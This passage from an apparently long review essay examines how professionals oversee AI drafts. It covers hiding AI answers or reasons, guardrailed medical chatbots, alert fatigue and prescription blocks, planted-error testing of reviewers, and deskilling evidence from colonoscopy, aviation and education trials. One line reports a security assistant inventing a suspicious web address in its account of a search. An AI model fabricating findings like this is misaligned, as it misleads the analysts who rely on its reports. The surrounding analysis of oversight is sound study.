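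On 26 alerts, analysts also deleted the draft's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. A manager reading only the filed report would not know that the draft had included this statement. A hospital that wants to review how its doctors handle uncertain cases needs to keep the original draft as well as the signed version.

The analysts used the assistant much more once it attached screenshots of the sources it had searched, although only three alerts came before that change. They could check a screenshot at a glance, but had to repeat a search to check the assistant's written account of it. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered that the assistant had invented it.

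### Showing the answer and hiding the reasons

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) reversed Gajos and Mamykina's approach by showing some evaluators the AI's answer without its reasons. Their field experiment with the innovation competition MIT Solve, reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals. Some worked without AI, some saw only its recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written justification.

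Across 3,002 decisions, the justifications made evaluators more likely to follow the AI but did not improve the quality of their decisions. In this version of the paper, both groups with AI did better than the group without it. A later version makes a stronger case for hiding the reasons. The technology journalist Heather Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without justifications. Evaluators who saw justifications were especially likely to follow the AI in rejecting proposals that an expert panel would have passed.

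The justifications may have replaced checking. In an eye-tracking study of hospital shift planning, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants who got explanations spent more time looking at them and less at the plan they were supposed to judge. They accepted the AI's advice about as often as before. But in an earlier paper on the MIT Solve experiment, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), evaluators who engaged more closely with the AI's output overruled it more often, especially when they could see its reasons. Reasons may therefore help people who examine them, although people who already disagreed with the AI may have looked longer.

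De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, advise companies to withhold the AI's reasons when staff screen ideas. They also suggest having an AI make the strongest case for an idea before anyone scores it. The advice to withhold reasons shouldn't extend to every task. In the shortest-path experiment, full explanations protected people from wrong suggestions, and people could check an explanation by adding up the distances. An evaluator has no comparable way to check a prediction that a new venture will fail. This difference may explain why the two experiments disagree, though neither tested it.

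The MIT Solve experiment also doesn't show that people need the AI's answer, because no group saw the AI's reasons without its recommendation. A hospital deciding whether to show staff only the evidence or only the answer would need an experiment that compared the two.

### What Google's guardrailed AMIE withholds

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, a Google medical chatbot that withholds its answer from the patient but not from the doctor. The chatbot asks patients about their symptoms and medical history by text. A second AI program checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain a personal diagnosis or treatment advice. A doctor later reviews the case and decides whether to send the patient advice or arrange a follow-up.

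By then, the system has drafted the advice. The doctor sees the transcript and a note with four parts: what the patient reported, the objective findings, an assessment with likely diagnoses, and a plan. A message to the patient appears beside the note, ready to edit and send. This is much like the ibuprofen draft with a longer file attached, and she could again approve it without thinking.

The researchers tested the system on 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. It avoided giving individual medical advice in 90% of consultations, and its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases after the doctors' review. The doctors approved its message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of cases. Reviewing a case took about 40% less time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study.

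The note's standard format would make it easy to withhold the answer from the doctor too, because the first two parts are mostly evidence and the last two are the AI's conclusions. A clinic could show her the transcript and the first two parts, and withhold the assessment, plan and draft message until she had recorded a diagnosis. The tool would then save her less time, and Vedadi and colleagues did not test whether she would make better decisions.

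### Can a selection of facts be neutral?

Even a tool that draws no conclusion has to choose which facts to show. If it shows the doctor only the March kidney result, she can guess that the answer is to stop the ibuprofen. If it leaves the result out, she may assume there is nothing to worry about. Either way, she could follow the tool's selection as uncritically as a drafted reply, and the selection would be harder to challenge because it contains no claim to reject.

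A clinic could reduce this problem by fixing the list of facts in advance. For every question about ibuprofen, the tool might show kidney function, current drugs and any history of stomach ulcers, regardless of what the AI would have concluded. The doctor would read some irrelevant facts, but their presence would no longer hint at an answer. A fixed list can't cover unusual cases, so she would still need access to the whole file. Researchers could test a tool by removing an important fact from its selection and counting how many doctors looked for it.

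### Asking another chatbot

If the official tool withholds its answer, some doctors will paste the patient's question into a general chatbot, which has no access to the patient's file and leaves no record with the hospital. Their colleagues may not know about it either, as in *Lifetime Well*. Banstola and colleagues note that security analysts already use general chatbots for answers.

Withholding the tool's answer can still be useful even if doctors could ask an outside chatbot instead. Copying out a case takes time, and sharing a patient's details with the chatbot may break privacy rules, so many doctors wouldn't bother for a routine question. But a doctor is most tempted to use one when she is rushed or unsure, which is also when she is least able to check what it tells her. Letting her see the official tool's answer after she has recorded her own would give her less reason to use an outside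 chatbot.

### When the hidden answer is right

Withholding could also harm patients by hiding a correct answer. Suppose a doctor who sees only the evidence is right in 80% of cases. If she also sees the AI's answer, she is right in 95% of the cases where the AI is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. Withholding lowers her accuracy by 15 percentage points when the AI is right and raises it by 40 when the AI is wrong, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than 27% of cases (15/55). These figures are invented, but as with deciding first, the case for withholding gets weaker as tools improve.

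The AMIE study gives some reason to take this objection seriously. The doctors' edits improved the quality of the AI's diagnoses in about four of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. The doctors were working from a written record of a conversation they hadn't conducted, which is an unfamiliar way to practise, and Vedadi and colleagues say their study probably underestimates clinicians. But if doctors made a good diagnosis worse even when they could see the AI's reasoning, hiding the diagnosis might have led to more mistakes.

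Withholding an answer matters more when an error would be more dangerous. If a parent's message suggests diabetic ketoacidosis, the tool should warn the doctor at once, because a delay could kill the child. For a less urgent question, the tool could hide its answer until the doctor has written hers, then show it only if the two conflict on something that could hurt the patient. This would recover many of the correct answers that withholding loses, but it would not catch a mistake that the doctor and the tool both made.

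## Do delays, warnings and required reasons work?

Hospitals were using friction, such as warnings and extra steps, long before generative AI, and their trials show that it can change doctors' behaviour a great deal. The evidence that friction helps people catch an AI's mistakes is much weaker, because few experiments have measured this and their results are mixed.

### Warnings that doctors ignore

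When doctors order drugs by computer, the software can warn them about a wrong dose or a dangerous combination. But Strom and Schinnar (2011) report in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* that clinicians tend to ignore most pop-up warnings, a tendency researchers call alert fatigue.

A doctor who ignores warnings may be responding sensibly to how seldom they matter. Suppose she sees 50 a day, and only one would change her decision. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take more than eight minutes. After a few weeks she learns that clicking past a warning is nearly always harmless, and because the important one looks like the other 49, she clicks past it too. A banner reading "Check this draft for errors" above every AI reply would have the same weakness, because it would appear whether or not the draft contained errors.

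### A block on two drugs

*Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) tested a warning that clinicians couldn't just dismiss. The warning was about ordering warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. The trial began in August 2006 with nearly 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals. When clinicians in a randomly chosen half ordered both drugs, a pharmacist phoned them, which was already normal practice. For the other half, the computer blocked the order unless the clinician phoned the pharmacy or stated that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

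Clinicians dropped the order for at least ten minutes after 57.2% of the 194 blocks. In the comparison group, clinicians did so in 13.5% of the 148 cases that would have triggered a block.

The block also delayed or prevented treatment that patients needed. One patient received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient who needed it to prevent infection went without it. Two others got their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. These four were among only 52 patients whose orders had triggered the block. Penn Medicine, the health system where the trial took place, reported that none of them came to harm. The university's ethics board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to leave the comparison group without the block. After six months, the board ended the trial because of the delays.

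The trial counted every dropped order as a success, even though some patients needed both drugs. It therefore shows that clinicians often obeyed the block, but not that they reconsidered what the patient needed. Strom and Schinnar add that nobody knows whether the benefits outweighed the delays, because that would require finding out how many patients on both drugs went on to bleed. Clinicians also dropped the order less often after the first three months, although the two groups still differed at the end. Some may have learned how easily they could get past the block with a phone call.

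A block makes sense if an order is nearly always wrong and a colleague can lift the block within minutes. Few AI drafts meet both conditions. A clinic could block any reply that recommends ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin, but not every reply that mentions a drug.

### Writing a reason that colleagues can see

Antibiotics don't work on colds or flu, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. In a trial published in 2016, Meeker and colleagues tried to reduce this among 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Some of the clinicians got a software prompt to write a reason when they prescribed an antibiotic for an illness that didn't seem to need one, and the reason went into the patient's record.

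In a pilot trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, this kind of prompt summarised the treatment guideline for the patient's illness and told the clinician that colleagues would be able to see the reason given. If the clinician gave no reason, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A clinician who cancelled the prescription didn't have to write anything. The prompt did not appear for patients with chronic conditions, such as heart failure, that exempted them from the guideline.

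*Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, an article from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, covers the main trial and its follow-up. Unnecessary prescribing fell in every group, including the comparison group, but fell significantly more among clinicians who had to give reasons. When the 18-month intervention ended, these clinicians prescribed antibiotics at 6.1% of visits that didn't call for them, compared with 14.2% in the comparison group. Among clinicians whose software only suggested other treatments, unnecessary prescribing did not fall significantly more than in the comparison group.

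Writing a reason demands much more of a doctor than clicking a button. She can click "Confirm" without reading the question, but to write a reason she has to find something about this patient that justifies the drug, or leave a poor excuse where the next doctor will see it. She also knows before she decides that other doctors will be able to see her reason, which is one of the conditions under which Tetlock found that accountability helps. The trial can't separate the effect of writing a reason from the effect of making it visible to colleagues.

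The effect didn't last after the prompts stopped. Over the next year, the rate rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among clinicians who had been giving reasons and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the comparison group. The difference between the two groups was no longer significant. Other clinicians in the trial had received monthly emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers. Their rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% and was still significantly lower than the comparison group's. The researchers suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the on-screen prompts disappeared, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves. They advise institutions to consider keeping such measures long term.

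The method may transfer poorly to AI drafts. Prescribing an antibiotic for a cold is nearly always a mistake, so discouraging it is usually right, but approving an AI draft is usually correct. A doctor who had to justify every approval would soon paste in the same sentence each time, and could even ask an AI to write it. Required reasons are more promising for a small class of approvals that are often wrong.

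### Questions about the AI's plan

Some AI tools show users a plan before writing a long document. In an experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. In three of the tasks, the researchers planted an error in the plan, which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, went through one of four versions of the next step, then rated the work again and wrote feedback for the AI.

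- **Assumptions:** They chose a step in the plan and said what the AI had assumed, either picking from a list or writing their own answer.
- **What if:** They chose the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** They answered the assumptions question, then the what-if question.
- **No question:** They clicked "Proceed".

People who answered the assumptions question accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was the only statistically significant one in over-reliance. Neither question clearly did better or worse than the "Proceed" button, so the experiment gives only weak support for the paper's conclusion that the assumptions question reduces over-reliance.

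A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, appears to contradict that conclusion. In that analysis, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high for people who answered the assumptions question as for those who clicked "Proceed". But it also implies that people did better on the tasks with planted errors, when the raw results show that they did worse. The analysis probably has right and wrong answers reversed. If so, it supports using the assumptions question, but the paper doesn't address the contradiction.

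The two questions also differed in how they were written. GPT-4o had listed possible assumptions for each step of each plan, whereas the what-if questions came from a template. The tailored lists may have drawn people's attention to faults in the plans. A clinic that asked "What has this draft assumed about the patient?" without suggesting any assumptions might get a different result.

Participants found it most helpful to answer both questions, although this didn't significantly reduce over-reliance either. Answering more questions may feel like a more thorough review, but Ghosh and colleagues didn't test this explanation. In separate interviews with 12 people, several said the what-if question made them think in more depth, and one called it "more mental work than I expected". But people can think hard about a plan and still miss its flaws. User ratings are therefore a poor guide to which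 design works, as they were in the 2021 experiment with meals.

### Six awkward chatbots

Friction is useful only if the extra effort goes into the work. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write short paragraphs with six deliberately awkward chatbots. Two asked users to contribute more before the chatbot replied: one required a prompt of at least 20 words, and the other asked users to draft their own answer. Another two hid the reply unless users held down four keys at once or moved a slider that revealed it for 15 seconds. Of the last two, one gave only one sentence at a time and the other only asked questions.

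Compared with an ordinary chatbot, all six awkward versions took longer and increased both people's workload and their sense that the writing was their own. People needed about three minutes with the ordinary chatbot and more than six with the version that required long prompts. On average, every awkward version took longer than writing without AI, so a clinic where friction had that effect might as well turn off the drafts.

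Some versions of the chatbot kept people more involved. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's recall of their own text averaged 0.38 after using the ordinary chatbot, about 0.78 after using the one that only asked questions, and 0.88 after writing alone. Recall matters to a professional who may have to defend what she signed. But Chen and Gero didn't plant errors, so their study can't show whether friction helps people notice errors.

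Other versions mostly made people struggle with the interface or work around it. One participant said they were preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" when the text disappeared. Another reached the minimum prompt length by typing strings of repeated letters.

A simple delay can have the same problem. If the "Approve" button stays grey for 20 seconds, the doctor can use the time to look up the patient's kidney result, or she can answer an email. A 30-second wait seemed to help in the 2021 experiment, but those participants didn't have a full inbox to deal with.

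### Which choice does the friction make harder?

A delay, warning or required reason nearly always makes one choice harder than another. The antibiotic prompt made it easier to cancel the prescription than to go ahead with it. A designer who adds a similar step to an AI tool may require it when professionals override the AI, which makes it easier to agree with the AI.

| Design | Easier choice | Harder choice |
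|---|---|---|
| Drug block | Drop the order | Prescribe both drugs |
| Antibiotic prompt | Cancel the prescription | Prescribe, and leave a reason on the record |
| Allegheny County's rule for high risk scores | Investigate, as the tool advises | Close the case, with a supervisor's approval |
| SimClinician | Confirm the AI's assessment | Override it, with an attestation |

*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) describes a simulated dashboard for psychologists assessing depression and post-traumatic stress. A psychologist can confirm the AI's assessment with one click but has to complete a short attestation to override it. In 480,000 simulated cases, making overrides harder raised acceptance of the AI's assessments by 22.9 percentage points.

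All the psychologists in the study were simulated. They followed a rule that turned overrides they only weakly preferred into confirmations, so the simulation was bound to find that friction increases agreement. The size of the increase depends on settings the researchers chose, and real clinicians might react quite differently.

Cenacchi and colleagues treat the higher acceptance as a benefit, but it is one only if the overrides it prevents would have been mistakes. Under two of the three decision policies they simulated, friction also made clinicians less likely to rate a patient as more ill than the AI did, by two to three percentage points. They present this as a way to avoid unnecessary referrals, but the AI might have underestimated how ill some of those patients were.

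An explanation of an override is useful because it tells the vendor what may be wrong with the tool and gives the doctor a record to rely on if someone later questions her decision. But if she can approve a draft without explaining anything, disagreeing always takes more work, on top of any legal risk. A fairer design would require the same small effort either way. In the ibuprofen case, the doctor could pick the fact in the patient's file that decided her answer, whether she sends the draft or rejects it.

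Making overrides harder could still be right for a tool whose users mostly make its answers worse, but a hospital would first need to measure whether they do.

### Planting errors in the queue

Airports have an established way to check whether screeners who rarely see a threat are still looking for one. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds or fails to, the software reveals the test and records the result. The airport learns what share of the fake threats its screeners catch, and the screeners can't safely assume that the next bag is harmless.

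A clinic could do the same by adding a fictitious patient to a doctor's queue. The patient's file shows failing kidneys, and the draft reply recommends ibuprofen. If the doctor approves the draft, the software stops the message and shows her what she missed. A law firm could alter a brief before the partner reviews it, for example by replacing a cited case with a real one that doesn't support the argument.

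A clinic that plants errors in AI drafts can measure the share its doctors catch. With enough of these tests, it could also see whether doctors miss more errors late in the day or after a long run of good drafts. To find out whether a delay or a required reason helps, it could introduce one for half its doctors and compare how many planted errors each half catches. It would also have to count how often each half rejects sound drafts, because a doctor who rejected every draft would catch every planted error.

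A month of tests would give only a rough estimate of how often one doctor catches them. Suppose she approves 120 drafts a day and one in 100 is a test. In 20 working days she sees 24 tests. If she catches 12, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%, so the clinic shouldn't judge her on that result. Twenty such doctors would see 480 tests in the same month, enough to estimate their overall rate to within about five percentage points.

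Doctors might recognise a patient they have never met as a test, and reviewers may learn to look only for the kinds of error that the tests include. A planted error could also do harm. If a law firm replaced a citation in a brief as a test and forgot to restore the correct one, the partner would file a false authority. Firms could avoid this by testing people on copies of old briefs, but reviewers would then know it was a test.

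### Forty minutes a day

If a delay, warning or required reason adds 20 seconds per case, a doctor who approves 120 drafts a day would spend an extra 40 minutes a day on them. Over 220 working days, that adds up to nearly 147 hours, or more than three and a half working weeks. Clinics that adopted AI drafts to save time would be tempted to remove the added step, and doctors would be tempted to bypass it.

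Friction takes much less time if it applies only to risky cases. Suppose 2% of the drafts contain a serious error, so the doctor sees 2.4 of these errors a day, and half of them are in the riskiest tenth of cases. Suppose also that she normally catches a third of the errors, but catches half with friction.

| | Friction on every case | Friction on the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Cases affected per day | 120 | 12 |
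| Extra time per day | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Errors in those cases | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Extra errors caught per day | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Extra time per error caught | 100 minutes | 20 minutes |

Selective friction catches half as many extra errors in a tenth of the time. The clinic could use some of the time saved to give each risky case two minutes instead of 20 seconds. That would take 24 minutes a day and might catch more errors than a short pause on every case. The doctor would also see the extra step 12 times a day instead of 120, so she should take longer to tire of it.

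But the clinic has to know which cases are risky. It could use fixed rules, such as flagging any reply about an anti-inflammatory drug to a patient with weak kidneys, but those rules need complete data. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of warnings about blood thinners, 16 of 243 alerts (6.6%) were false because of incomplete data. Missing data can also hide a danger, because a rule can't flag a kidney result that only another hospital has. The clinic could also use the AI's confidence to pick out risky cases, but that won't catch errors the AI makes confidently.

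Delays, warnings and required reasons could also apply only when the doctor and the AI disagree. That takes little time, but it penalises the doctor for disagreeing if she has to do the extra work. Sending disputed cases to a colleague for a quick second look would avoid some of that penalty, provided the doctor doesn't have to write a long referral.

Adding a pause only to risky drafts could also make doctors less careful with the rest, because they may take the absence of a pause to mean that a draft is safe. The breast-screening readers seem to have treated scans that the AI hadn't marked in much the same way. In the example, the other 108 cases contain 1.2 errors a day, of which the doctor normally catches a third. If she caught only a sixth, she would miss 0.2 more errors a day, which would cancel the whole gain from the risky cases. A clinic could check for this by putting some of its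 planted errors among the drafts without warnings. It could also add the pause to a few ordinary drafts at random, so that doctors couldn't treat a draft without one as already checked.

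## Do professionals lose skills, and can a tool's design prevent it?

A pause or a planted error can get a doctor to examine a draft carefully, but she still has to recognise what is wrong with it. Suppose she carefully examines 80% of faulty drafts and recognises the fault in 60% of those. She then catches 48% of the errors (0.8 × 0.6). If years of approving drafts halve her ability to recognise faults, she catches 24%. Examining every draft would raise that only to 30%, so signatures, delays and warnings can't make up for the lost skill.

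Loss of skill could also weaken accountability in court. Malpractice law compares a doctor with competent colleagues, so if most of them can no longer spot a fault, a patient will find it harder to show that missing it was negligent. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, argues that the rules of professional responsibility assume a profession will keep producing experts. Cline says lawyers become experts partly by drafting arguments, following connections in their research and learning how sure to be when the law is unclear, and that AI-assisted work disrupts all three.

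Losing a skill (deskilling) affects a reviewer differently from never learning it (never-skilling). A partner who hasn't drafted a brief for ten years may still notice that a case doesn't support an argument, because she once read hundreds of cases herself. A junior who has only ever edited AI drafts lacks that experience, and may be signing briefs in ten years.

### Learning the AI's mistakes

Professionals can also learn the AI's errors. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) uses the term mis-skilling for cases where wrong or biased output becomes part of how a clinician reasons later. For example, a trainee who reads hundreds of drafts saying that occasional ibuprofen is fine may come to believe this is true for every patient, including those with weak kidneys.

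In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute asked volunteers to classify images of invented tissue samples and gave some of the volunteers help from an AI that consistently got one type of image wrong. When they no longer had the AI, the people who had used it still made its error more often than people who had never seen its advice. The volunteers had no medical knowledge that could have contradicted the AI, so the result applies more to trainees than to specialists.

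A mis-skilled reviewer may be more dangerous than an unskilled one. A trainee who knows she can't judge a draft might ask someone, but one who has learned the AI's mistake will approve it confidently. Requiring her to answer before she sees the AI's draft wouldn't expose the mistake, because she would make it too.

Greengrass adds that trainees may rely on AI most in ambiguous cases, which would also teach them the most. This is a prediction from theories of learning, and Greengrass proposes ways to test it.

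### Colonoscopies in Poland and Japan

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

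*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the results. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A heavier workload might also explain the fall in the detection rate. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The study didn't report how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths. The later patients also included more men, but that should have raised the detection rate, because men have more adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre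 Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), was cautious about concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 28 years, so the doctors may instead have changed how they searched. Zhou cites a study in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when detection software was running. A habit of waiting for the software's marks could carry over to procedures without it. A habit should be easier to correct than a lost skill, but a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient in either case.

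The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before (0.062 per procedure, then 0.063). They found cancer in six patients before and eight after, too few cases to show a modest change. So the growths they missed were probably mostly less serious.

If the fall is real, the software may help less than it appears to in the trials that support it. Across 44 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that using the software may have made some doctors worse at the procedures they did without it, which would lower the second figure. Zhou replies that nobody can know this without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI.

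*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at a single Japanese centre where half of the endoscopy rooms had detection software. The study matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, then tracked detection with a running tally of whether doctors did better or worse than expected. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived kept up a higher rate even in the rooms without it. The other doctors showed no significant change in those rooms.

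A February 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, points out that in the Japanese data, doctors found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm or larger in the rooms without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter argues that these differences are too large and consistent to be chance, and suggests that the software distracts doctors by pointing out trivial growths.

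Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the study didn't randomly assign patients to rooms, so the rooms without AI may have received sicker patients despite the matching. Invasive cancers also tend to be easier to see than tiny adenomas. For distraction to explain the whole difference, the software would have to have made doctors miss about half of the cancers present. Screening programmes should investigate distraction urgently, but it is a different problem from deskilling. Sicker patients would have raised the detection rate without AI throughout the three years, so a decline over time should still have shown unless the mix of patients also changed.

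Detection fell at the Polish centres even though they continued to do some procedures without AI, chosen by examination date. Regular practice without AI therefore may not explain the Japanese result, although half the rooms there had no AI. The two studies differ in length, patients and doctors' starting skill, any of which might explain the contrast.

A better test would randomly assign doctors, rather than patients, to work with or without AI for several months, and then have all of them work without it. It would also need to include beginners, because the Polish doctors were veterans and the Japanese study excluded procedures by novices, so neither study could test for never-skilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examines both effects in a prospective Norwegian trial of doctors with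 different levels of experience.

### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors, and they seem to lose some skills faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

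Pilots' hand-flying skills also decline somewhat. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach and found that recent practice predicted precise flying better than total experience did. The two results are compatible because a pilot can lose some precision and still fly acceptably.

Casner's pilots had trouble with skills close to those a reviewer needs. A doctor checking a draft has to keep her own picture of the patient and notice when the information she is given is wrong. Casner and colleagues also found that pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these thinking tasks. The researchers suggest that pilots may keep the skills by closely following what the automation does. With only 16 pilots, the study can't show whether wandering attention caused the problems, but it gives some hope that careful review can serve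 as practice.

### Answers, hints and giving up

Randomised experiments can show whether a tool's design affects what people learn. In the most relevant one, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a tutoring version of it, or no AI. The researchers instructed the tutoring version to give hints and withhold the answer.

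During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI. The tutor's hints therefore prevented the harm, but the improvement during practice led to no measurable gain in the exam.

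The tutor's instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and common student mistakes, whereas the ordinary chatbot got about half the problems wrong. Some of the chatbot's users may have failed the exam because they had learned bad methods (mis-skilling) rather than because they had skipped the work. The students were poor judges of the damage, since those who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less.

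Even an AI that is always right can leave people worse at working without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, participants could ask GPT-5 for help with 12 fraction problems. It had the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had had access to it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

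That comparison was unfair to the AI group. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with the AI could pass by copying its answers. They dropped 43 of the 163 people working alone but only six of the 191 with AI, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. In the second experiment, they used a short test taken before the AI appeared to decide whom to exclude. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% for the AI group against 77%), which was still statistically significant. The gap in skipping shrank to three points and could have been due to chance. Liu and colleagues report the same overall pattern in the reading experiment.

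The results in the second experiment also varied with how people said they had used the AI.

| Use of the AI | People | Solved without AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group, never offered AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the comparison group, as did Bastani's students who used the tutor. But these people chose how to use the AI, and the third row suggests that this self-selection affected the results. Not using the chatbot couldn't have improved anyone's fractions, so the 37 non-users were probably more able or more determined from the start, even though this didn't show on the three easy problems in the first test. Similar differences could explain part of the gap between people who asked for hints and those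 who asked for answers. Participants also earned the same fee however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to persist after losing access to the AI.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin for the AI company Anthropic, reports an experiment in which 52 programmers, most of them junior, completed two coding tasks to learn an unfamiliar Python library. Half of them used an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI users averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. The AI users finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

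This is discouraging for anyone who expects junior staff to check an AI's code, because debugging is the part of programming that most resembles review. Programmers who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them what the quiz tested. Among the AI users, those who handed over the coding scored below 40% on average, while those who asked the AI for explanations or asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more. These groups were small, and participants chose their own approach, as in the fraction experiment.

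### The Minnesota law students

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the University of Minnesota Law School that contradicted the researchers' prediction that early AI use would weaken later work. About 100 second- and third-year students, who had a financial incentive to do well, each played a law firm associate working for a partner. They worked on an obscure subject, restrictions that stay attached to an object when its owner sells it.

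| Task | Time limit | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the law from five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a memo applying the law to a client's situation | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise that memo | 20 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The researchers told the AI group how to use the tool. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the four authors, explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students uploaded the sources and had Gemini draft a statement of the rule. They then had to read the sources themselves, check the draft against them and ask follow-up questions about anything unclear.

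AI improved the summaries by 50% to 70%, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and students finished them faster. On the multiple-choice questions, the two groups averaged almost the same score, 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers out of six. In the third task, students who had used AI for the summary wrote better memos without it, by 24% according to GIPA's *The research synthesis* (2026), an unsigned review of research on AI in education.

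Schwarcz attributes this to AI having helped students understand the rules, because early AI use no longer made a difference to the memo once the researchers adjusted for the quality of each student's summary. But Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* mentions that students could consult their own summaries while they wrote the memo. Those who had used AI had better summaries to work from, which would also explain the adjusted result. If they had understood the law better, they should also have done better on the multiple-choice questions, which they answered without notes, but their scores were no higher. With only six questions, though, the test could have missed a modest difference in understanding.

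A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that 75 minutes was too short for students without AI to absorb the sources. One of the trial's authors replied that the sources were only 12 pages long, that the team had tested the time limit in advance, and that students without AI took 69 minutes on average. But with an average that close to the limit, many students probably used all their time, and some might have written better summaries with more.

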